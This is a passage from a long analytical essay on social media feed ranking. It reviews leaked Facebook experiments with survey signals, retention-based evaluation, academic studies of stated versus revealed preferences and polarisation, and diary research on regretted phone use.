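In 2020, according to leaked company documents, Facebook tested using predicted answers to a "worth your time" question as a factor in ranking political posts. Over 15 days, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

This result is somewhat surprising, because Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, writes that people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". In his experience, answers to most such questions are highly correlated with engagement but often negatively correlated with objective measures of quality. Both findings could be true. A false story about a rigged election might get good survey answers and still lose views if it had ranked high mainly because of angry comments and shares. Posts with fewer comments but better survey answers would then overtake it.

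A later test used the survey as a measure of success instead of a ranking signal. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dislike a post, using light forms of negative feedback such as clicking the X in its corner. A 2022 analysis found that adding this model to the ranking improved several survey results compared with a control group:

- "Worth your time" rose by 3.3%.
- Ratings of whether posts helped people understand political issues rose by 3.9%.
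- Ratings of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%.

The prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. The model learned from people hiding posts, and the answers to separate questions improved. These results are more convincing than a rise in the same answers a model was trained to predict, which was the easiest test for Meta's interest survey to pass. A platform may therefore be able to get some of the benefit of a survey from a hide button, even though few people press it.

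In its best-known survey experiments, Facebook asked people about the world instead of about themselves. In 2020 it had them judge posts from their feeds as either good or bad for the world. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), says that posts that reached many people were more likely to be judged bad for the world, which alarmed some employees. A team trained a model to predict this answer and moved such posts down the feed. People then saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

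The team tried again, pushing down more posts but less strongly. This version left a greater number of objectionable posts in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman, Joe Osborne, told the Times that Facebook never changed its News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. That may be true, but the team wrote in its summary that it tried a different approach because sessions had fallen. An undated internal Facebook plan for other ranking tests also lists sessions among the "core growth metrics" to check.

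A person can want to see a post and still think it bad for the world. The answer is also ambiguous, since someone might call a report of a massacre "bad for the world" because of the event and not the report. The fall in sessions may therefore partly reflect people losing posts they wanted to see, and the experiment doesn't show that Facebook knew what its users wanted and chose growth instead. It is better evidence about how Facebook weighed survey answers against visits than about what each user wanted from the feed.

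The question's wording reportedly appealed to Facebook because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Cunningham explains that platforms are under pressure to show less offensive or harmful material but don't want to look as if they are judging it, and a survey lets them attribute the judgement to their users. In 2020, he writes, Facebook told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to users' preferences.

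### Effects that take months

Most platform tests last two weeks or less. This is usually long enough to learn whether a change helps or hurts, according to Sigerson and colleagues. In 200 Netflix experiments, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months of data 95% of the time.

Changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions. Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking score for a random group of users. The biggest effects came from the terms that push down clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, it was less active than other users. YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks,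 but after three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

People probably need time to learn that a feed has become better or worse. They click on a misleading headline right away, but they start visiting less only after many such disappointments. A platform that tests a survey signal for two weeks may therefore see the loss in clicks but miss the later gain in visits.

This could have happened in the first "bad for the world" test, though it's impossible to tell from the published account. Some of the posts Facebook demoted may have been disappointing, in which case sessions might have recovered. Others may have been upsetting or partisan posts that people kept coming back for. Cunningham reports that platforms often lose retention when they demote sensitive material such as abuse, nudity and extreme partisan content, but that demoting clickbait usually improves retention.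 A long test would have shown which effect was stronger.

Even when the direction of an effect stays the same, its size can change. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily active users takes about a month to reach half of its long-term size. If such an effect grows smoothly towards its final level, a 14-day test ends when it has reached

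1 − 2^(−14/30) ≈ 0.28

or 28% of that level. Meta's gain of 0.030 in sessions could thus be several times larger in the long run. It could also fade, as novelty effects do. Fourteen days are too few to tell.

Most of what is known about how well survey predictions track long-term retention is still private. At the earlier workshop, which covered signals other than engagement, several platforms said that at least one of their item-level survey models correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys did not, and the result depended on the wording and on whether the platform defined retention by views or by sessions. Participants knew of no clear public evidence. Cunningham mentions one apparent success, in which Facebook asked people whether they would like to see more posts like the one shown. This seems to have raised both retention and many objective measures of quality. Meta's study now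 adds public evidence, but it covers only the next day and a two-week test.

### Why overall satisfaction hardly moves

Using a survey signal in ranking rarely changes people's reported satisfaction with the platform as a whole enough for an experiment to detect, even if it improves their feeds. Two platforms at the earlier workshop had used surveys of overall satisfaction to evaluate changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes affect the answers too little to measure reliably.

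Even one of Facebook's largest ranking changes had little effect on users' survey answers. In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to exchanges between people. The number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5% compared with a group that kept the old ranking. In later measurements, the effects on satisfaction with the feed and on how relevant people found it were barely significant or not significant. Ranking changes also generally made no detectable difference to whether people said they thought the company cared about them. An internal document from 2020 called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

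Well-being is even harder to change. Workshop participants estimated that a ranking change typically shifts broad outcomes such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If life satisfaction on a ten-point scale has an SD of 2, an effect of 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point.

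By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask about 314,000 people in each group. To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, it needs about 157,000 answers in each group and has to ask nearly 8 million people in each. Only the largest platforms can survey that many people, and they would have to interrupt many users for every change they tested.

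In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the move to meaningful social interactions and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and a group that had spent six months without it. If half of the respondents were in each group, the survey would probably have detected an average effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The average effect on respondents was therefore probably very small, but some may have been strongly affected. Participants pointed out that an average change of 1% may be a change of 10% for a tenth of users and none for the rest. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most people and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder.

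These experiments also miss effects that depend on everyone's feed changing at once. For example, publishers change their headlines to suit the ranking, and both groups in a test then see the new headlines. A null result therefore doesn't show that ranking has no effect on well-being.

Narrower questions have worked better than questions about general well-being. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to make people happier overall. Another suggested asking about a whole session. This is broader than asking about one video, and a ranking change is more likely to affect people's answers about a session than their answers about their lives.

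### Return as the standard of success

Meta judged its survey questions by whether people came back, which is understandable because satisfaction and well-being are so hard to measure. But this standard could defeat the purpose of the surveys, which platforms adopted to learn what behaviour doesn't show. If platforms keep only the questions whose answers predict behaviour, they may get better at forecasting visits without learning any more about whether people are glad they came.

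People who feel unable to stay away also return. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep visiting a feed that holds them longer than they want if each visit does them some good on balance, so a return visit rules out only the worst feeds. It may show even less when people open an app out of habit. Meta's question doesn't help distinguish these cases because it asks people what they expect to do, not what they would like to do. Someone who is trying to quit but expects to fail should answer "very likely".

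Evidence on return visits is consistent with this worry but doesn't confirm it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) compared how soon people came back after sessions of different lengths. After sessions of more than 20 minutes, the median time to the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter than after briefer ones, and the same pattern held at all nine cut-offs tested, from 2 to 38 minutes. One would expect long sessions and quick returns both from people who love an app and from people who can't leave it alone. However, the study also found that on this platform, saving items and exploring a subject in depth were among the best predictors of retention, while the volume of shallow browsing was often misleading.

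When a retention measure such as next-day return becomes a target, a platform can also raise it in ways that may weaken its link to long-term use. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe gave the example of a company that finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, day-7 activity rises, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60.

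Companies reply that a better experience and higher retention go together. Bakhshi and colleagues describe their result as "natural alignment" between user experience, platform growth and content quality. A group with two decades of collective experience working in and studying large platforms argues in Lawfare that companies that want to last have to look beyond engagement to the health of the platform. Cunningham says executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement to get it.

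The best experimental support for this reply comes from a test in which Facebook sent some users fewer notifications. Time spent fell at first, but the team suspected the loss would be temporary and kept the test running for a year, according to a 2022 post on the company's blog *Analytics at Meta*. Usage gradually recovered and eventually exceeded that of people who got the normal number, and users were also more satisfied. The test is valuable because the company measured satisfaction separately instead of inferring it from usage. Facebook's experiment with clickbait and ad farms also supports the companies' view, since a worse feed eventually reduced activity.

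Needless notifications and misleading headlines annoy or disappoint people, and someone who is annoyed often enough will use an app less, so retention is a reasonable measure of success for changes that reduce them. It is much less informative about a feed that people enjoy for an hour but wish they had closed after twenty minutes, because the experience may not drive them away. None of these experiments measured whether people regretted the extra use.

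Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge some of their study's limits. In their October 2025 preprint, they presented the results as evidence for focusing on "long-term value and sustained user retention". They are more cautious about the same results in the version published in 2026, adding that next-day predictions and a 14-day test "do not by themselves establish longer-run user value effects". In both versions, they note that the question covers a single video, not the rest of the session. In an ethics checklist at the end of the published paper, they state that they discuss the risk of "optimizing for retention at the expense of well-being", but the discussion doesn't address it.

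The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) instead treats the preferences people express directly through controls and settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value, where platforms have it. The alternatives include surveys and quality indicators that users choose themselves. This approach avoids counting every return to a platform as a success, but the institute acknowledges that only a fraction of people use controls.

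Meta could test the objection by ranking videos for one group by predicted answers to the return question and for another by predicted "worth your time" answers. A few months later, it could ask both groups, including people who had left, whether they were glad of the time they had spent. If the first group visited more often but was less glad of it, ranking by the return question would be benefiting Meta more than its users.

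## What independent experiments found

Academic researchers can't run A/B tests inside a platform's own system, so they build a small recommender system, ask people to judge the feed a platform gives them, or change that feed with a browser extension. Their studies are much smaller than the companies' tests, but they measure outcomes that those tests mostly left out, such as whether people feel better off.

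### What people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) compared recommendations based on what people want to read with recommendations based on what they would like to want. In a preliminary study, 898 people rated 52 posts of news articles on two 100-point scales: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?" They also said how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. The researchers trained models on these now-or-later answers for 42 of the articles to predict the "actual" and "ideal" ratings of the other ten.

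In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants gave only the now-or-later answers and did not have to say what they would ideally read. Each person then got one recommendation from the ten remaining articles: the one with the highest predicted "actual" rating, the one with the highest predicted "ideal" rating, or one picked at random. The two models often ranked the same article highest, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people for whom their top articles differed. Among these people, the "ideal" model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal.

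| | "Actual" article | "Ideal" article | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 | −0.18 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
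| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |

The ratings use a seven-point scale. The SD figures are approximate because they were calculated from the published test statistics, assuming two groups of equal size.

People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but thought their time was better spent. A platform would therefore end up recommending the paternity scandal if it asked users "did you enjoy this?" and the finance tips if it asked "was this worth your time?" Anwar and colleagues assume in their model that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. This experiment suggests that the assumption holds only for some questions.

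The commercial benefits are less certain than the benefits to readers. Nobody paid anything or came back to use the service, and almost half of the people in a pilot study said they would pay nothing. Khambatta and colleagues expected the "actual" articles to make people keener to read similar ones in future, but found no difference.

The reading conditions were also artificial. Participants chose between the recommended article and one picked at random, whereas a person scrolling a feed can ignore both. They then had to read the recommended article regardless of their choice. On a real platform, people would get nothing from an article they didn't open. If 40% of people opened the "ideal" article and 52% opened the "actual" one, the "ideal" article would have to benefit each reader 30% more to produce the same total benefit.

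A large platform would probably lose more clicks than this experiment suggests. Where the two models disagreed in the preliminary study, people rated the "ideal" model's choice 14.8 points higher on "ideal" and only 4.4 points lower on "actual" than the "actual" model's choice. The "actual" model was therefore not much better at picking articles with high "actual" ratings. A company with years of behavioural data could predict clicks far more accurately. The researchers had also selected the ten articles for the size of the gap between people's "actual" and "ideal" ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how often the two conflict in an ordinary feed.

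### Twitter users judge their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people about a feed they already used. In February 2023, before Twitter became X, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each one came from.

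For each tweet, the survey asked people whether they wanted "to be shown tweets like" it when they used Twitter. They could answer yes, no or indifferent. They also reported which emotions the author expressed and which they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's opponents, and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

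| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

The algorithm's political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile, by 0.24 SD each, and made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 SD. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's tweets, but also a little happier.

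Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this algorithm than with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm served users' revealed preferences better than their stated ones, especially in politics. The extra time could still have had some value, since people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall. But that preference was 0.06 SD, which is very small for a system meant to find what each person wants.

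Part of the gap may have come from strangers' tweets, which the algorithm could add, while the chronological feed contained only tweets from accounts people followed. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* by looking only at posts from followed accounts. They asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in each post. They then compared each person's ranking of these values with the values in the posts.

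People's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. A mismatch in values doesn't always mean that a post is unwanted, because someone who values caring may want to read about cruelty in order to oppose it. Still, the two studies used different measures, and both found that the algorithm departed from what users said mattered to them.

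Epstein and colleagues also found a possible cause. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply in order to argue, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An algorithm that weights replies this heavily could show people more of the posts they argue with. The evidence is thin, though, because only 149 people supplied engagement data and replies made up 6.8% of their recorded actions.

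### A feed ranked by stated preference

Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed based on users' answers. They scored each of a person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

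But almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat would lose many of the tweets in which Republicans insulted Democrats, but keep those in which Democrats insulted Republicans. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

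This result is hard to generalise because the pool of tweets was small. Milli and colleagues had to fill ten places from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. People might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. But a platform choosing from thousands of tweets could fill the entire feed with tweets from the reader's own side. It would also have to predict people's answers, whereas the researchers could use the real ones, so its feed would probably differ less from people's current feed than the researchers' feed did.

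The participants also skewed young and Democratic. In this sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election study. Judging twenty tweets in a row may also have tired people, although the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

Milli and colleagues tried a variant that breaks ties between tweets a person rated equally. Suppose a person says "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to nine and "no" to five. A ten-tweet feed would include all six wanted tweets and four of the nine that the person is indifferent to. Any four would satisfy the person's stated preferences equally well, so the variant chooses those that don't express hostility towards political opponents. It greatly reduced hostile content and did not show people more tweets from their own side than the other two feeds did.

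This compromise is attractive because it never replaces a tweet someone wanted with one they wanted less. But it depends on having only three possible answers. A survey prediction model gives almost every tweet a slightly different score, such as 0.412 or 0.415, so exact ties are rare. The platform would have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a tie, and a wider margin would override more of what people say they want.

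### Race, religion and political party

An earlier study, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), suggested that survey answers would make feeds less biased towards people's own group. It started from the psychological finding that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones. If that finding is right, an algorithm trained on quick actions should be more biased than one trained on careful choices.

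In their model, a person's chance of engaging with a post depends on its value to them, u, and on a penalty, b, that applies only if the post comes from another group:

chance of engaging = 1/(1 + e^(−u(1 − b)))

Suppose a person gets the same value, u = 1, from two posts, one of which is from an out-group. With no penalty, the chance of engaging with either is 73%. When the person decides slowly and the out-group penalty b is 0.1, the chance of engaging with the out-group post is 71%. When they scroll quickly and b is 0.5, it falls to 62%. A feed that ranks by engagement will then put the out-group post lower, although the person values both equally. If the algorithm predicts engagement with a new post from the average for similar ones, and people neglect some out-group posts, it may rank all of them lower.

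Agan and colleagues first tested this idea in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose between films recommended by strangers whose names suggested they belonged to the participant's own group or another. People favoured recommendations from their own group, and did so more when the researchers rushed them. A recommender algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

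The researchers then studied two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed learns largely from quick reactions to friends' posts, while People You May Know, which suggests new friends, learns from a decision people make more carefully. Users said in a survey that they behaved more automatically when scrolling through posts than when considering friend suggestions. They also rated how much they wanted to see each post.

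Posts that people wanted to see ranked higher in News Feed. But among posts with the same rating, those from friends of the user's own race ranked higher. On average, own-group posts in the lowest quarter of users' ratings ranked nearly as high as out-group posts in the second-lowest quarter. In India, the researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims. They detected no bias in the friend suggestions in either country.

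The two algorithms differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that automatic behaviour caused the difference. The ratings may also be misleading. If white users exaggerated their interest in Black friends' posts, News Feed would look biased even if it matched what they wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have made the friend suggestions look biased too. This answers much of the objection, though people may be more honest about whom they want as a friend than about which friends' posts they want to see.

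If Agan and colleagues are right, ranking by users' ratings would show people more posts from other racial and religious groups, but in Milli and colleagues' simulation, it showed them fewer tweets from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, while the biases that Agan and colleagues studied are more automatic. That seems plausible, because people can give reasons for a political preference. A tweet from the other party often expresses an opinion that the reader rejects, whereas a friend's race or religion doesn't make their holiday photos less interesting. People also have less reason to hide a dislike of the other party from a researcher than to hide a racial or religious bias.

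The difference may also lie in the engagement data. On Facebook, people mostly ignore a friend's post that doesn't interest them, which moves similar posts down. On Twitter, they also reply to opponents, which can move similar tweets up. Ranking by engagement would then show people too little from other groups on Facebook and too much from the other side on Twitter, compared with what they say they want. Using survey answers to correct these errors would have opposite effects on the two platforms, even if people's considered judgements were equally fair on both.

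Agan and colleagues' distinction between automatic and careful behaviour doesn't explain Epstein and colleagues' results for replies. Writing a reply takes more thought than pressing "like", yet replies matched people's values least. A platform therefore can't find out what users want just by giving more weight to actions that take more effort.

Considered choices about politics can also be less partisan. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, found that prompting Facebook users to choose which news pages to follow made their selection less partisan and closer to their stated preferences. In a 2026 version of the paper, they describe a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 Americans, many of whom had built up their list of pages passively. Participants changed their lists substantially even when they got no new information about the outlets.

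These participants chose sources, while Milli and colleagues' participants judged individual tweets. Someone may sincerely want a balanced set of newspapers and still dislike most of the articles that challenge their views. To avoid narrowing the range of political views people see, a platform could therefore ask them which outlets they would like to follow, as well as whether they want more posts like the one on the screen.

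### Less polarisation, worse ratings

All these studies compare feeds mainly by their effects on the reader. A feed can also affect other people, for example by making its readers more hostile towards them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured both kinds of effect in a six-month experiment around the 2024 US presidential election.

The 9,386 participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each time someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server and displayed the version that came back. For the control group, the server left the order unchanged. Everyone else got one of five algorithms, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers:

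- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to find valuable.
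- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable and politically varied news sources.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers measured it with a 100-point "feeling thermometer" and questions about having friends in each party. They measured people's experience of the platforms with four questions from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing survey. The questions asked whether, in the last two weeks, people had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

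| Algorithm | Polarisation | Quality of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 SD* | −0.016 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD |
| Add News | −0.044 SD* | −0.068 SD* |
| All five together | −0.027 SD* | −0.038 SD* |

An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level. Taken together, the algorithms slightly reduced polarisation but also slightly worsened people's reported experience. The thermometer gap between the parties fell by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades.

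The evidence for the worse experience is stronger than the evidence for lower polarisation. The estimated effect on experience is 3.2 times its standard error, compared with 2.3 times for polarisation. Polarisation was also one of ten preregistered main outcomes, and the more outcomes a study tests, the more likely one will look significant by chance. The 1.5-point change in the thermometer gap would not be statistically significant at the 5% level on its own.

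Both effects might be larger if a platform adopted the algorithms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants spent less than ten minutes a day on the three sites while using it. Writers and politicians had no reason to adapt to a feed that only a few thousand people saw. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers screened more than 250,000 people to find their participants, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. However, the treatment groups were no more likely to drop out of the surveys than the control group.

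### Short questions in the feed

Stray and colleagues also placed questions in people's feeds, about one a week, to detect short-term effects. The extension filled in the names of the platform and the opposing party in the questions.

| Subject | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the other party | "Please indicate how you feel toward [out-party] using the scale below" | 0 (very unfavourable) to 10 (very favourable) |
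| Interest in politics | "How interested would you say you have been in the political campaigns" over the previous fortnight? (After the election: "in politics") | Five options, from not at all to extremely |
| Feelings about the feed | "Reading [current platform] today makes me feel angry, sad, or disgusted" | Five options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree |
| The other party's attitude to violence | How would an average supporter answer "How much do you feel it is justified for [out-party] to use violence" for political ends? | 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely) |
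| Violence after the election | If your own candidate won a disputed vote, how likely would [out-party] voters be "to engage in violence"? | The same scale of 0 to 10 |
| Empathy | "I find it difficult to see things from [out-party] point of view" | Five options, from strongly disagree to strongly agree |

None of the answers changed significantly, but the experiment collected too few of them to show that people's feelings had stayed the same. The question about anger, sadness and disgust got 2,297 answers in six months. The estimated effect was −0.016, with a margin of error of about 0.55. The experiment could have missed even a change ten times as large as the one in the Neely index.

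Questions in a feed can detect such changes under better conditions. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in the summer of 2024 that changed how much partisan hostility 1,256 users of X saw. Seeing less of it made participants feel less negative about the other party, and their answers to short questions in the feed showed changes in anger and sadness.

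Stray and colleagues' in-feed questions didn't cover whether a post was worth the person's time or whether they wanted to see more like it, so the experiment can't show how its algorithms would have scored on the item-level surveys that platforms use. Its evidence that people disliked the changes comes from the Neely questions, which cover two weeks of use.

### When users and society want different things

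*Add News* produced the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the largest negative effect on people's experience. Whether a platform adopted it would therefore depend on whether it judged it by polarisation or by the Neely questions. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two possible reasons for the worse experience: the researchers had little opportunity to test and refine the algorithms with users, and news about the other side may be depressing.

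The wording of the Neely questions may have contributed to the decline. People who see more news will see more reports of wars and crimes, and may say they have come across content that is "bad for the world" even if they are glad to be informed. Stray and colleagues report the four questions as a single index, so the decline could reflect more bad experiences, fewer good ones or both. The decline was concentrated among Democrats, whose index fell by about 0.05 SD, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.015 SD among everyone else.

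A feed can improve relations between the parties without people liking it less. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation about as much as *Add News* did, without a detectable effect on people's experience. It reordered posts without adding or removing any. *Challenging Stereotypes*, by contrast, worsened people's experience without a detectable reduction in polarisation. These comparisons are tentative because the experiment was too small to distinguish the algorithms' effects on polarisation.

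The results for time spent were also inconclusive. Across all five algorithms, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that making a feed better for society doesn't necessarily make it worse for business. On their evidence, though, the changes made feeds slightly worse, on average, for the people using them.

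Such conflicts can be expected because people rate a post by what it does for them. A tweet that mocks their opponents may amuse them, and their survey answers about it don't account for its effect on the people it mocks. In Milli and colleagues' simulation, hostility towards the reader's own side fell because readers had asked not to see it, but hostility towards their opponents remained.

Platforms could respond by giving social effects their own weight in the ranking score. The objection is that this lets a company or a group of researchers decide which political attitudes a feed should encourage. Polarisation is less obviously harmful than fraud, since people sometimes have good reasons to think badly of a party. Stray and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it.

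Users could help make that decision if platforms asked them about the rules as well as the posts. Milli and colleagues cite a survey by Rathje and colleagues in which American adults said that social media platforms amplify divisive content but shouldn't. Someone can hold that view and still say "yes" to a tweet that insults the other party, so a platform that asks only about individual tweets won't learn that they object to amplifying divisive content.

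## What diaries and field experiments show about regret and addiction

Someone can enjoy each of forty videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the tenth. A question about a single post can't reveal this regret. The experiments on feeds compared posts, articles and rankings, and didn't include questions about whether people had stayed in an app longer than they meant to. To study whole sessions, researchers have asked people to keep diaries of their ordinary phone use, and have run field experiments that paid or helped people to use their phones less.

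### Asking several times a day

Psychologists call the diary method experience sampling. People answer short questions during the day, often right after the activity being studied, so they have less to remember than in a questionnaire about the past month. Each person also answers many times, which lets researchers compare a person's bad sessions with their good ones, instead of comparing heavy users with light users, who differ in many other ways.

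Regret varies much more between one person's sessions than between people. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,445 ratings of social media sessions from 21 people. Stable differences between people accounted for about 20% of the variance in regret, and differences between sessions of the same person accounted for the other 80%. A single questionnaire gives each person one score, so it can capture at most the 20% that comes from differences between people.

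Suppose two students both report an average regret of 3.5 out of 7, but one rates every session 3 or 4, while the other gives 2 to most daytime sessions and 6 to those after midnight. They would look identical on a monthly questionnaire, although the second student has a specific problem with late-night use. Some of the 80% must be noise, since people don't always rate the same experience the same way twice, but noise would not produce regular patterns such as more regret at night.

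Experience sampling takes a lot of effort from participants, so the samples are small and the people in them are probably unusually motivated. Frequent questions about phone use may also change how participants use their phones.

### Purpose and activity

An app such as Instagram combines private messages, friends' posts, search and recommended videos, so a rating of the whole app covers very different activities. *Reflect, Not Regret* (Cho et al., 2021) first studied regret feature by feature. It found that people regretted passive activities, such as scrolling through a feed, more than active ones, such as searching and messaging. People also regretted being sidetracked by recommendations after opening an app for something else.

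Cho and colleagues' software identified the features by reading each app's internal layout, so the method was hard to extend to new apps and an update could break it. Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) used screenshots instead in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*. They followed 17 Android users in the United States for a week in the summer of 2024.

The study's software picked some of each person's phone sessions at random. It never picked a session within 10 minutes of the last one it had picked, and the chance of picking one then rose steadily to 100% at 120 minutes. During a chosen session, each time the person stayed in an app for more than five seconds, the software asked why they were using it. The possible answers were to communicate, find information, get something done, be entertained, browse social media, or no specific goal. The software then took a screenshot every five seconds.

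At 8 pm, participants looked through the day's screenshots and rated each app session on a seven-point scale of agreement with "I feel regret about this phone use session." Guo and colleagues waited until the evening to avoid interrupting people and because regret may take some reflection, since it involves comparing what one did with what one could have done.

Participants rated 3,946 app sessions. They most regretted sessions they had begun with no specific goal, followed by those they had begun in order to browse social media. Sessions for entertainment and for information came next, with no significant difference between them. Participants regretted sessions for communication less, and those for getting things done least. One participant said she was less likely to regret using Facebook when she was deliberately taking a break than when she was avoiding a task.

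GPT-4o, a language model, sorted 34,313 screenshots from five social media apps by activity. It agreed with the researchers' labels 79% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 88% of the time. The researchers left out X because even people often couldn't tell its recommended feed from its feed of followed accounts.

Participants regretted sessions of mostly recommended content more than sessions spent on followed accounts, search or messages. They regretted reading comments about as much as viewing recommendations, and they regretted messaging and search the least. When Guo and colleagues considered these factors together, purpose, time spent and the share of recommended content each helped predict regret, but the choice of app had no statistically significant effect.

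Recommendations may not cause the regret associated with them, because people tend to see them later in a session. On Instagram, people usually began with messages and posts from accounts they followed, and moved on to recommended posts after about a minute. By then they may already have finished what they came for. Controlling for session length removes only part of this difference. To test whether recommendations cause regret, researchers would have to remove them for a random group of users and see whether regret falls.

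Guo and colleagues also tested whether people regret being sidetracked, using sessions that began with an intention to communicate or to browse.

| Purpose on opening the app | What the person then did | Sessions | Average regret (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicate | Only communicated | 46 | 2.87 |
| Communicate | Did other things as well | 90 | 3.02 |
| Browse social media | Any activity | 181 | 3.95 |

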